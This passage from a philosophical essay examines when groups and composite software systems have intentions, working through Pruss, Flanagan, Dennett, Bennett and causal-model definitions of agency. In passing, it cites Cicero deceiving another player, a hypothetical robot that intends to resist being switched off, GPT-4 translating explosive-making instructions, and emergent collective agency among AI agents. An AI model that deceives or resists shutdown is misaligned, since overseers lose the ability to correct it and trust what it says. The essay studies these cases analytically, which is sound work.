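A more direct reply is that false beliefs don't prevent anyone from having intentions. The party that denies global warming has still decided not to support cuts, and a lobbyist could use that decision to predict how it will vote in parliament. Moen himself describes a woman, Linda, who ignores climate evidence because she wants to keep consuming as much as before. He regards her as an agent despite her false belief, and presumably she intends to go on consuming.

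Moen's objection undermines the first premise if strategic voting makes the group's decisions erratic. If the workers deny the danger in March to protect their wages and affirm it in June to get a grant for repairs, then little about the company's conduct in July follows from either decision. Whether strategic voting has this effect depends on the group, so the objection shows only that some groups that vote on reasons don't settle on anything for long.

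### Whether somebody ends up intending the decision

The votes in Copp's and Pettit's cases show that no member favours the outcome. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that no member intends it, and people often intend things they don't favour. A bailiff can intend to evict a family while wishing the court had ruled the other way.

Ludwig's view of corporate intention builds on this. He thinks that when people say a company intends something, they are really talking about what its members intend in their roles. On this view, "the company intends to install the safety equipment" might be true because the chair intends, as chair, to sign the contract, the treasurer intends, as treasurer, to release the money, and the remaining owner intends to let them. All three oppose the sacrifice as private individuals but intend it as officers of the company, and the company has no further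 intention of its own. Fourie reports a related objection to French from Manuel Velasquez, who held that a corporation's actions always originate in its members, even though the corporation shapes what they intend.

One can accept part of Ludwig's point while doubting his general theory. The company can't install anything by itself, so somebody has to call the electrician. If that person knows about the vote, she intends the installation. From then on, at least one member intends what the group decided, so the third premise is false.

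In a small group of people, the two premises are rarely true at the same time. The first premise requires the decision to guide the company's conduct, and once somebody begins to carry it out, somebody probably intends it. A defender could point out that the decision comes before anyone's intention to carry it out. If the workers vote online and a computer works out the result at midnight while everyone is asleep, then until somebody wakes up and reads it, the company has a decision that no member intends to carry out. But nobody acts on the decision during those hours, so it does not yet guide the company's conduct.

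In a larger organisation, one clerk can leave a number in the payroll unchanged while another orders cable and an electrician fits it. Each intends to do their own job, and possibly none of them knows that the company is giving up a pay rise to pay for safety. The two premises could then both be true. But a manager usually assigns the jobs and knows what they are for. For nobody to know this, the company would need a routine that turns decisions into separate tasks without anyone having to understand the whole.

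Having an intention is also different from being its source. The woman who rings the electrician does so because the company voted for the work, and she would cancel the appointment if the company reversed its decision. Her own opinion of the plan hardly matters. This is good evidence that the group's decision explains what she does, and it supports the conclusion that a group can settle on something before any member intends it and against all their wishes. For most human groups, it doesn't support the stronger conclusion that the group acts on an intention that no member has.

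### A law passed for incompatible ends

A group may settle on an action and carry it out without having any purpose in doing so. In *Against group intentional action*, Pruss (2024) imagines three rulers who unanimously pass a law. Each thinks that one of three things is good in itself and the other two are bad, but they disagree about which one is good. Each believes that the law will promote the one they think is good and reduce the other two.

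| | Hard work | Religion | Entertainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bad, will decrease | Bad, will decrease | Good, will increase |
| Bob | Bad, will decrease | Good, will increase | Bad, will decrease |
| Carl | Good, will increase | Bad, will decrease | Bad, will decrease |

Pruss argues that if groups ever act intentionally, passing a law should be a clear example. But acting intentionally requires an intention, and he can't find one that belongs to the three rulers as a group. If the group has none, then groups don't act intentionally.

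Pruss is less confident about this than the argument suggests, because he noticed that a single person can be in a similar position. Debbie, a dictator, receives a card from a trustworthy expert and drops it in a dustbin before reading it. She finds three cards there, which state the views of Alice, Bob and Carl. One is the expert's advice and the other two are only handwriting exercises. She gives each card a one-third probability of being the expert's and enacts the law. She seems to intend to increase whichever of the three things is good and reduce the other two. Pruss isn't sure whether the three rulers can have this intention as a group, since none of them has such an abstract intention individually. That reason is weak on its own, because the dispute is about whether a group can have an intention that its members lack. But the cases also differ because Debbie's uncertainty would lead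 her to find out which card was genuine, whereas each ruler is certain and has no reason to investigate.

In the comments on Pruss's post, Daniel Lindquist replied that the rulers jointly intend to enact the law, whatever their motives. Two people can go for a walk together even if one walks for her health and finds it tedious, and the other walks for pleasure and expects no benefit. Pruss answered that people do a thing either for its own sake or as a means to something else. None of the rulers values the law for its own sake, so the group must have passed it as a means, but there is nothing the group as a whole wanted it to achieve.

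Pruss's answer makes the requirements for an intention too strict. Someone who finds "ring the bank" on yesterday's list and picks up the phone to do so intends to ring the bank, even if she has forgotten why she wrote it. An intention to enact the law could likewise guide the rulers as they draft it, publish it and appoint inspectors, even if they have no common end. This defends the second premise, but the third still fails because, on Lindquist's account, every ruler also intends to enact the law. Another commenter described a case that avoids this problem. A legislator might vote for a bill because he is sure it will fail and wants to tell his constituents that he supported it. If all the legislators did this, the bill would pass unanimously even though none of them intended it to become law.

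The rulers' case looks different if they vote on their reasons as well as on the law. Alice and Bob think that hard work is bad and that the law will reduce it. Alice and Carl think the same of religion, and Bob and Carl of entertainment. So the group judges by majority that all three are bad and that the law will reduce them. These judgments are consistent, and they give the group a goal that none of the rulers has.

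Whether this is the group's end depends on what the rulers do afterwards. Suppose they vote after a year on whether to keep the law, and each votes to keep it if at least two of the three things have changed as he or she wanted. If all three things have decreased, the rulers keep the law unanimously. If only two have decreased, they repeal it by two votes to one, but if only one has, they keep it by the same margin. No sensible end would explain this pattern, so Pruss seems to be right about rulers who vote only on the law. If they instead record their majority view of each thing and amend the law whenever one of the three increases, their conduct follows from an end that none of them has.

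### Intentions fixed by a rule

Groups can also act on decisions that conflict with their own stated reasons. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of the nine US Supreme Court justices voted to uphold a law about who could sue in federal courts. Three relied on one ground and two on another, and a majority of the Court rejected each ground. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but people still say that the Court upheld the law.

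Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, uses this case to challenge List and Pettit, who argued that people rightly ascribe intentions to groups and expect those intentions to be rational. Because no acceptable rule for combining the members' attitudes always produces rational results, they inferred that some group intentions don't follow from the members' attitudes by a rule. Flanagan replies that this overlooks how people find out what a group intends. A prime minister knows what she intends and can tell her spokesman, but a company can't do this, so its spokesman has to learn what its members decided and know which votes count as a decision of the company. Flanagan concludes that any group intention people can identify must follow from the members' attitudes by a rule, and therefore that some group intentions are not rational.

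In his abstract, Flanagan calls group agency "non-rational", but his argument supports only the weaker claim that it is not wholly rational. He calls an intention rational if it fits the agent's beliefs about what justifies the action, and the Court's decision in *Tidewater* doesn't fit the majority's views in this way. He still expects groups to meet some lower standard. If majorities prefer one plan to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first, he doesn't think people would credit the group with an intention. List and Pettit suggest that when a group's judgments conflict, its members could then vote on which one to revise. Flanagan accepts that this might make the group's intentions rational, but notes that it would add another rule and that courts don't hold such votes.

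A company's actions can also reveal its plans. If a supermarket chain buys land near a town, applies for planning permission and advertises for a store manager, its competitors can tell, without knowing how its board votes, that it intends to open a shop there. Flanagan thinks that behaviour without testimony can reveal attitudes such as anger but not a decision to offer a particular contract. This claim is plausible for a decision a company has only just made, but much less so for a plan it has been carrying out for a year.

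Flanagan's conclusion threatens the argument less than it might seem to. He accepts that groups have intentions and denies only that these are independent of the members' attitudes. A group's intention can follow from its members' attitudes without being one of them, just as the total of three bills depends on the bills and may equal none of them. The premise-based procedure is a rule over members' attitudes, and it can commit a group to something every member rejects. If Flanagan is right, List and Pettit lose the claim that a group's intentions are independent of any such rule.

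### When the members are software

Replacing the members with software modules weakens some of these objections but raises new problems. In the workers' company, somebody had to ring the electrician, whereas in the purchasing system a few lines of ordinary code send the order to the supplier when all three conditions are met. Those lines would send any order that met the conditions, so it would be odd to say that they intend this one. The system can therefore act on a decision without any component intending it, which small groups of people can rarely do. But if the code instead tells a language agent to get 500 boxes of paper by Friday, and the agent compares prices and chooses a supplier, there is as much reason to say that the agent intends the purchase as that the system does.

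Ludwig's approach is also harder to apply inside the system, because modules that only answer yes or no don't seem to intend anything in their roles. A defender of his view could appeal to the intentions of people outside the system. The shop's owner intends the system to keep the shelves stocked, and calling an order "the system's intention" might be a loose way of talking about hers. This works well enough for routine orders. If the system orders a product that the shop has stopped selling, the owner's intention doesn't explain the order as well, and Ludwig's defender would probably say that the system malfunctioned and nobody intended the purchase. That is reasonable for a program that has merely followed an incomplete rule.

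The third premise is also much easier to satisfy when each module checks only its own condition, because none of them has a view about the order. But that shows very little about the system, so for such designs the argument depends almost entirely on the first two premises.

A system can also divide a decision among components that do each have a view on the whole decision. Moen describes a group, taken from earlier work by Dietrich and List, in which one set of experts decides whether something is true and another decides what follows if it is. A bank could build a similar system with two language models, one to determine whether a payment is fraudulent and the other to determine whether that kind of fraud justifies freezing the account. Suppose the first model classifies a payment as fraudulent but too small to justify a freeze, while the second would freeze an account for such a fraud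 but classifies this payment as genuine. Either model would leave the account alone if it made the whole decision. The system freezes the account because it uses each model's answer only to the question assigned to that model. Moen calls his example a very special case and notes that defenders of group agency might dismiss such cases as rare. In software, though, it is common to assign each question to a specialised component.

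Moen's objection about strategic voting mostly doesn't apply to modules, because they have no stake in the result unless their training gave them one. He argues that people are easier to treat as agents than groups are because a person doesn't contain smaller agents who mislead one another. Someone who closes her eyes to avoid a second piece of cake is managing herself, with no hidden agent inside her doing it. By that standard, a system whose modules have no stake in the result is more like a person than a political party, even though its modules may make mistakes, as people's eyes and memories do.

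Language models might distort the vote without voting strategically. If one prompt asks a model whether a document meets four criteria and whether the system should approve it, the model could adjust its answers on the criteria to match its overall verdict. Asking each question in a separate request would make that harder. List and Pettit showed that every member of a group may vote against what they believe if each expects the others to do so and would rather conform. Models that see one another's answers before voting could produce the same result by copying, whether or not they have preferences.

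Pruss's problem is common in software, but engineers can partly design around it. Suppose three modules all recommend a price cut, one to clear old stock, another to attract new customers and the third to match a competitor. If the code counts only the recommendations, the system is like the three rulers, with an action but no common end. If each module instead gives a probability for every possible benefit and the code averages them, the system is more like Debbie. It has one set of probabilities, which it could use to decide which sales figures to check and whether to keep the lower price. Averaging turns disagreement among the modules into uncertainty in the system, a step that human committees find hard.

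The most serious new difficulty concerns the first premise. When the workers lose the vote on their pay rise, they accept the result, perhaps grudgingly. They stop asking for the money, plan their household budgets without it and remind one another of the decision when somebody proposes spending the savings on something else. The company's later conduct follows from its decision largely because its members accept it. Software modules don't accept decisions, so unless the code that counts their answers also stores the result, nothing is left to guide what the system does next.

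The purchasing system could be built in two ways. The first version sends an order for 500 boxes and deletes the result of the vote. If the supplier turns the order down, the system does nothing until the modules vote again the next day, possibly with a different outcome. The second version writes "500 boxes by Friday" to a file and keeps it there until the boxes arrive. If the supplier turns the order down, the system tries another supplier and doesn't spend the money on other purchases in the meantime. The modules and their votes are the same in both versions, and no module intends the order in either. But only the second version has something that settles on an outcome and guides the system's later actions towards it, so the first and third premises both seem true only of that version.

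An engineer can also test what the system has settled on by editing the file, a method Flanagan didn't consider for human groups. She can change "500" to "50" and watch whether the system stops looking for suppliers once it has found 50 boxes. This way, she doesn't have to infer the intention from the votes or rely on the system's announcement of it. A language model that makes such an announcement may be no better informed than a company's spokesman, as when Cicero's language model explained the attack on Russia without access to the planner's calculations.

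## Tests for purpose in a system made of parts

An engineer who opens the right file can edit a stored instruction and see how the system's behavior changes. Customers, regulators and rival firms usually can't do this, and even the engineer may not know which of several hundred files matters. Anyone who can't find or edit the right file needs tests based on what the system does.

### Predicting a system by treating it as rational

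In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance starts from what the thing is made of and the laws of physics, as when a cook foresees what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from an alarm clock's setting when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given what it has been in a position to learn, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. She then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Someone who knows chess but no programming can predict in this way that a chess computer will not take her knight, because it would then lose a rook a few moves later.

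Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer, not just something convenient to treat as one. Whether the predictions succeed is an objective matter, although an observer can find out only by trying the strategy.

This test suits composite systems because it doesn't depend on the number of parts. A shop's purchasing system would pass if "it wants to keep paper in stock and knows how much there is" predicted its orders well. But a thermostat also passes, in a modest way, because we can predict that it will turn off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. Dennett even recalls an electrician who protected his water pump by reasoning that lightning wants the best way to the ground and sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. Since even a thermostat can pass, we would learn little about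 the purchasing system from the fact that it passes.

### What Pettit asks of a group

In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) holds that an agent pursues its goals across significantly different circumstances and is guided by some representation of those circumstances. Successfully predicting a system's behavior is therefore not enough to show that it is an agent. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit doesn't count it as an agent, because it copes only with changes in the sun's angle. He contrasts it with a simple robot that sets fallen bottles and cups upright. The robot has to find each object, register its size, shape and distance, and choose its movements to suit.

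Many groups that act together lack this flexibility. Suppose strangers on a beach form a human chain and rescue a drowning child. They share a purpose, but nothing in the group's organisation determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the child had been stuck on a crumbling cliff. A company or a club, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, and those procedures keep working when its people change.

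Pettit's other four elements explain how people achieve this. The members must knowingly go along with their roles, even if unwillingly. They must accept some voice as speaking for the group. They have to construct that voice, because majority voting can lead a group to contradict itself. For example, they can check each new vote against earlier ones and reopen the question when the votes conflict. The group can then make commitments.

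Pettit's requirement that members acquiesce hardly applies to software. He includes it because people regard what they do for a group as their own action, for which others may blame them. He accepts that a hive of bees acts much like a single organism without such acquiescence, and in this respect the purchasing system is closer to a hive than to a company.

Commitment carries over better, and it gives people another way to recognise an agent, by dealing with it. When an authorised spokesman announces that a company intends to deliver on Friday, his announcement gives the company that intention, provided that its members go along with it, rather than reporting one it already had. So if the company fails to deliver, it can't excuse itself by saying that it was mistaken about what it intended, and if it promised to deliver, a change of mind is no excuse either. Its customers rely on the promise,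 complain if the company breaks it, and see what the company does next.

Cicero would do badly on this test because its promises did not constrain its planner. A purchasing system could do better if its code copied every promise it made to a supplier into the file that controls payments.

### Blocking the order

The simplest way to test for flexibility is to block a system's usual route to an outcome and see whether it finds another. Suppose the supplier turns down the purchasing system's order for 500 boxes of paper. If the system only reports that the vote approved an order, it has reached a decision but has no aim. If it tries another supplier, splits the order between two smaller ones or borrows paper from another branch, its behaviour is purposive.

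One successful detour is weak evidence of purpose, though. A programmer may have written a line of code that tries the second supplier if the first refuses, which gives the system two fixed responses instead of one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a condition that deals with such cases. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of some chemical. A desire for food isn't needed to explain this, because the same stimulus always produces the same movement. The desire becomes a good explanation when an animal gets food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and the episodes have nothing in common except that each was a chance to get food.

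Under Bennett's unity condition, one may ascribe a goal to a system only if the goal unites episodes that no single mechanism covers. A thermostat fails this condition, and so does a purchasing system with a list of two suppliers, since "try the next name on the list" describes everything it does. A system that responds to one refusal by haggling, to another by changing the brand and to a third by ringing a branch comes much closer to meeting it. Bennett accepts that meeting the condition is therefore a matter of degree.

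The same reasoning helps to establish what a system's aim is. When a monkey gives a warning cry, it may want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or it may only want them to climb a tree. To decide between these, Bennett looks for situations in which the two come apart, such as one where a monkey that knew about the leopard would do something other than climb. For the purchasing system, the comparison might look like this:

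| What happens | If the aim is to place the order | If the aim is to have paper in stock |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier turns down the order | The system tries another supplier | The system tries another supplier |
| The supplier accepts, but the lorry never arrives | The system does nothing | The system orders again |
| Another branch sends 500 boxes before the order goes out | The system orders anyway | The system cancels the order |

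The lost lorry separates the two aims, whereas a refusal from the supplier, the more obvious test, does not. Mistakes don't count against an aim in the same way. If a delivery record wrongly shows that the paper has arrived, the system may stop looking for it, just as a frog that eats flies may snap at a piece of bark. The system can still have the aim if its behaviour would usually have succeeded in situations that look the same to it.

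Even a clear pass leaves open whether a single component, such as a language agent that does the buying, has the aim as well.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

Sending the paper before the system has ordered any is an example of a more general test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to define intention formally. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it were that outcome guaranteed. In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, which also destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the payment, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He foresees the loss of the car but doesn't intend it, since he would light the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

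The definition also covers means to an end. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were certain to turn up. If fetching the coffee requires the robot to resist being switched off, it also intends to resist.

To state the definition, let *π* be the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, and let *π′* be another policy it could have followed. *U* is the agent's utility, a number that measures how good a result is for it, and E stands for the expected (average) value. The agent intends the outcomes of some set of variables *Y* in a set of circumstances *W* if, for some alternative *π′*,

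E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π′*, with *Y* fixed in *W* as *π* would have made it]

and if this stops being true once anything is left out of *Y* or *W*. The second requirement excludes side effects. Guaranteeing both the insurance payment and the loss of Alice's car would also remove Bob's reason for the fire, but the payment is enough by itself.

The paper's running example is a program that recommends videos. Half its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and a user watches any video that matches this preference or is addictive. The program gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. Always recommending addictive videos yields an average utility of 1, while always recommending comedy would yield 0.5, so the inequality fails. If everyone who prefers drama would watch whatever the program recommended, always recommending comedy would also yield 1, and the inequality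 would hold. The program therefore intends the drama lovers to watch, and a comparison with always recommending drama shows that it intends the comedy lovers to watch too.

Suppose next that 20% of users fall asleep with the app running, which counts as watching, and the rest are split equally between comedy lovers and drama lovers. Always recommending comedy would score 0.6. Guaranteeing that the drama lovers watch would raise the score to 1. Guaranteeing that the sleepers watch would add nothing, because they count as watching whatever the program recommends, so the program doesn't intend for them to watch.

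Ward and colleagues based their definition on one that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018, but they say the older definition gets the case of the sleeping users wrong. The older definition requires an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. If a sleeping user were worth more to the program than one who is awake, this would imply that the program intends its users to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend them to watch while awake.

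The result still depends on which alternatives an analyst allows. The program could also have earned 1 by showing all users what they prefer. If that is the only alternative allowed, no outcome explains why the program chose addictive videos, because both policies earn the same.

Observers often don't know an agent's utility, so the paper adds a behavioural version, in which an experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the agent does something else. The two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy whatever the experimenter changes, and switches only when it gains by doing so. The paper applies the behavioural version to an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it directly in front of the agent, the agent carried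 on to the end, so it hadn't intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

Language models are harder to test in this way, because a sentence that guarantees an outcome also conveys other information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm.

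A researcher could test Cicero by arranging a game in which England was certain to leave itself open to attack whatever Cicero wrote, and checking whether Cicero stopped sending its reassuring messages to England. If the messages continued, misleading England was probably not the reason for them.

### Whose policy and whose utility

The formal definition covers one agent that makes one decision, and Ward and colleagues leave the case of several decisions to future work. Before applying the definition to the purchasing system, an analyst has to decide what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole system, the policy maps the shop's data to an order, and the votes are part of how the policy works. If the agent is module B, the policy maps the data to B's three answers, and the other modules and the code belong to B's environment.

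The analyst also has to choose a utility. Suppose having paper on Friday is worth 10 to the shop and ordering it costs 4. Module B again rejects only the supplier, and the order goes out anyway. The table compares the system's order with not ordering, and it compares B's actual answers with a "no" on the budget, which would have blocked the order. In the last row, B gets 1 for each correct answer, and all three of its answers are correct.

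| Agent | Utility | Actual policy | Alternative | Alternative with the paper guaranteed | Does the agent intend the paper to arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Shop's profit | 6 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Module B | Shop's profit | 6 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Module B | Correct answers | 3 | 2 | 2 | No |

If the system and all its modules have the shop's profit as their utility, module B intends the paper to arrive even though its own answers imply that the system shouldn't order any. The other two modules also intend this, because each of them also cast a deciding vote. If the modules' utility is accuracy, only the system intends it. So unless there is independent evidence for the utilities, an analyst's choice of them can determine whether the system has an intention that no component has. A module's training might provide that evidence, but there may be none for the whole system, because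 often nobody trained it as a whole. The shop's profit is a natural choice, but it belongs to the owner, so the test may reveal only the owner's reason for running the system.

The behavioural version avoids the choice of utility but is too easy to pass. The purchasing system that deletes the result of every vote passes because, if someone puts 500 boxes of paper in the stockroom, the modules detect them and vote that stock won't run out, and the system doesn't order. Yet the same system does nothing when a supplier turns down an order. A thermostat also passes, because it keeps the boiler off if somebody lights a fire. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They also distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future, so their test wasn't meant to show that an aim persists. An engineer who wants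 evidence of a lasting aim should test the system both by supplying the paper early and by blocking the order.

### Whether machines and groups only act as if they intend

Some philosophers would say no such test can detect an intention, because it shows only that a system behaves as if it had one. Manuel Velasquez holds this view about corporations, and Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, holds it about large language models. Keshet distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, in which a state means something to the one who has it, from derived intentionality, in which other people supply the meaning. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a cold room has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because the reading means nothing to it. Keshet thinks a language model is in the same position. It is trained to predict the next piece of text, and picking that piece at random from a list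 of likely ones isn't choosing. It may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding.

Functionalists reply that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. On their view, a system really intends to restock, rather than only acting "as if" it does, if one of its states responds to deliveries and refusals in the right way and keeps producing new attempts until the paper arrives. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't show that a system's states mean anything to it. This is a fair objection to anyone who considers only inputs and outputs, but most functionalists also consider what happens between them.

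The thermometer is also a poor comparison for some composite systems. Its reading has no effect until somebody looks at it, whereas a file containing "500 boxes by Friday" can direct a system's purchases even if no person ever opens it. Bennett suggests how the file's contents could be about something without an interpreter. He thinks an animal's beliefs depend on how it would behave in various surroundings, so we can't discover them by examining the animal alone. But those facts about its behaviour hold whether or not anyone is watching.

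Keshet could still insist that the file means nothing to the system, and no experiment on its purchases would refute him. But his conclusion is about moral responsibility, which may well require more than a settled aim that guides conduct. The law often ascribes intent to companies on functional grounds without resolving the question. The objection also rules out more for AI than for companies, because someone who thinks that a company has only as-if intentions can still find real ones in its members. If Velasquez and Keshet are both right, a system built from language models has no real intentions at any level, and the only ones worth looking for are those of the people who built or use it.

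### Goals that fit anything

Functionalist tests for purpose may be too easy to pass. For any record of behaviour, somebody can write a utility function that the behaviour maximises, by giving 1 to exactly what happened and 0 to everything else. By this method, even a brick on a table achieves a goal by staying where it is. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) reads the intentional stance as admitting any object that we can usefully predict by assuming it will behave rationally. The word "usefully" excludes the brick's utility function, since nobody can write it without first knowing what the brick will do. Requiring observers to name the goal before watching the system prevents them from fitting a utility function to what it did.

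Naming the goal in advance doesn't solve a second problem, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised in a comment on jbkjr's essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021). If treating a system as an agent has predicted everything it has done so far, he asked, why expect that to continue in circumstances unlike any that people have observed? He was thinking of arguments that AI could cause human extinction, which depend on what a system would do in a situation that has never arisen. For example, treating the first CoinRun agent as wanting the coin predicted its behavior perfectly until the researchers moved the coin.

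In reply, jbkjr proposed requiring the description to hold in new circumstances as well, and added that it is more likely to do so if it mirrors the causes of the behaviour. Shah agreed. Another commenter on the essay, Chris Leong, gave the example of a metal ball that seems to pursue things because somebody is moving it with a magnet. The purchasing system could mislead an observer in the same way. If an employee quietly rings a second supplier whenever the first one refuses, the paper will arrive after every blocked order, and the software will appear to have an aim that belongs to the employee.

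These cases suggest an additional condition for counting an aim as the system's own. A state inside the system must explain how the system gets round obstacles that nobody considered when ascribing the aim, and there must be no simpler rule that predicts the same behaviour. A formal definition of collective agency in causal models has a non-triviality condition with a similar purpose.

An engineer could apply this to the purchasing system by first writing down the prediction that it will have 500 boxes of paper by Friday if it has any means of getting them. She would then make both regular suppliers unavailable and tell the staff not to help. If the paper arrives, she would edit the target and repeat the trial to confirm that the file drives the search. The version that deletes its votes would fail at the first refusal, and the version with a list of suppliers would fail when the list ran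 out. A language agent that kept the target on file and looked for new suppliers could pass, but it would probably also pass without the voting modules. To find an aim that only the whole system has, she would need to see the same flexibility in a system whose components don't show it when she tests them separately.

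## A causal-model definition of a collective agent

Testing a system and its components separately means asking what each would do if circumstances changed. Causal models are a standard way to answer such questions. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use them to define when several agents make up one. Like Dennett, they use prediction as the test. A group is a collective agent if treating it as rational and goal-directed correctly predicts what it does. They also specify what the prediction has to get right, including what happens when somebody interferes with the system.

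Their main concern is that simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals and abilities that none of them has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, lists this "emergent collective agency" as one way such systems can fail. The framework includes both new abilities and new goals, but groups gain new abilities much more easily. Two people can carry a piano that neither could lift alone, but we can't infer their goals from that. The definition by Jørgensen and colleagues concerns goals.

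### Policies as variables

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of the variables that directly affect it, plus some random noise. In a model of a shop, for example, sales might depend on the price and the weather. To intervene on a variable, an analyst replaces its equation with a fixed value. Setting the price to £5 changes sales but not the weather.

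An ordinary model of this kind shows how a decision depends on the available information, but not how that dependence would change if the world worked differently. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the policy behind it. Mechanisms can affect one another, so a change in how the world works can change a policy.

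*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse on ice. Cheese lies to the mouse's right 90% of the time and to its left otherwise. The mouse picks a direction but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. Heading right gets it the cheese 70% of the time and heading left only 30%, so it heads right. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse learns this, it will head left. It should also head left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three quarters of the time, because it will then usually end up on the right. In both cases a mechanism changes and the mouse's policy changes with it. Moving the cheese once, without warning, gives the mouse no chance to adapt.

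Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as anything that would switch to a different policy if its actions had different effects. A thermostat isn't an agent by this standard, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold rooms. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together form an agent. The same applies to most systems that developers train by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts if actions have different effects, but the finished policy usually doesn't.

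### What counts as an agent

Let *c* be a setting of all the mechanisms except one, and let *U* be a utility function. The remaining mechanism is an agent with utility *U* if, for every *c*, it selects a policy *s* such that

E[*U* under *s* and *c*] ≥ E[*U* under *s′* and *c*] for every alternative policy *s′*.

This standard of rationality is called best response, and the framework also allows others. The words "for every *c*" matter most. They rule out a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, which minimises the flow of water but would not change if the pipe were wider.

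As it stands, the definition counts everything as an agent, because every policy maximises *U* if *U* is always zero. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it responds differently to the same inputs under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This condition excludes the rock, and also a brick treated as having the goal of staying on the table.

Taken literally, the condition still excludes too little. A module that changes supplier whenever somebody updates the program next to it, for no reason connected with paper, would meet the condition, because its policy varies with the other mechanisms and it trivially maximises a utility that is always zero. Anyone who uses the definition to ascribe an aim should also check that the utility function rules out some of what the system might have done.

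### When a simple model can replace a detailed one

Jørgensen and colleagues test whether a group is an agent by comparing a detailed model that includes each member with a simple model that has one decision variable for the whole group. The group is a collective agent if the simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one and the group's variable meets the definition of an agent.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) sets out what makes an abstraction valid. A litre of gas contains about 10²² molecules, but an engineer can predict the effects of heating it from its temperature and pressure alone. Other summaries don't allow such predictions. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted one another. One type of cholesterol raises the risk and another lowers it,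 so two diets that raise the total equally can have opposite effects, depending on which type they raise.

The test of validity uses two translations. One, *τ*, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, and the other, *ω*, does the same for interventions on mechanisms. If *L* stands for the variables of the detailed model and *H* for those of the simple model, the condition is

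P[*τ*(*L*) in the detailed model after *y*] = P[*H* in the simple model after *ω*(*y*)]

for every intervention *y* that *ω* translates, where P is a probability distribution. On the left, the analyst intervenes on the detailed model and then simplifies the result. On the right, she simplifies the intervention and carries it out in the simple model. Both routes must lead to the same distribution. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the models must also agree about the undisturbed system. The abstraction is strong if, in addition, every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model.

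An abstraction can be valid for some interventions and not others. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, imagine 99 voters and a campaign that can run one or both of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements in the same way. A model with only the three group totals correctly predicts the effects of the advertisements. But if somebody bribes the third voter, it isn't clear how to represent that change in the model of group totals. So a claim that a group is an agent also needs to specify which interventions it covers.

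Beckers and Halpern also objected to choosing *ω* separately from *τ*, because a convenient choice can hide important differences between the two models. Jørgensen and colleagues choose it separately, with few restrictions, because they think the right restrictions depend on the application. This leaves an analyst a lot of freedom. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, nearly any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, even when the network can't do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that such a match shows that a network implements an algorithm, but argues that explanation depends on whether the match generalises. It seems right to require this for collective aims too, so an analyst should fit the translation to some interventions and test it on others.

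### An actor, a critic and two suppliers

In the simplest actor-critic system, the critic scores each possible action by forecasting its reward. The actor maximises the forecast reward of its action, and the critic minimises the squared difference between that forecast and the actual reward. Neither maximises the actual reward, yet the pair seems to pursue it.

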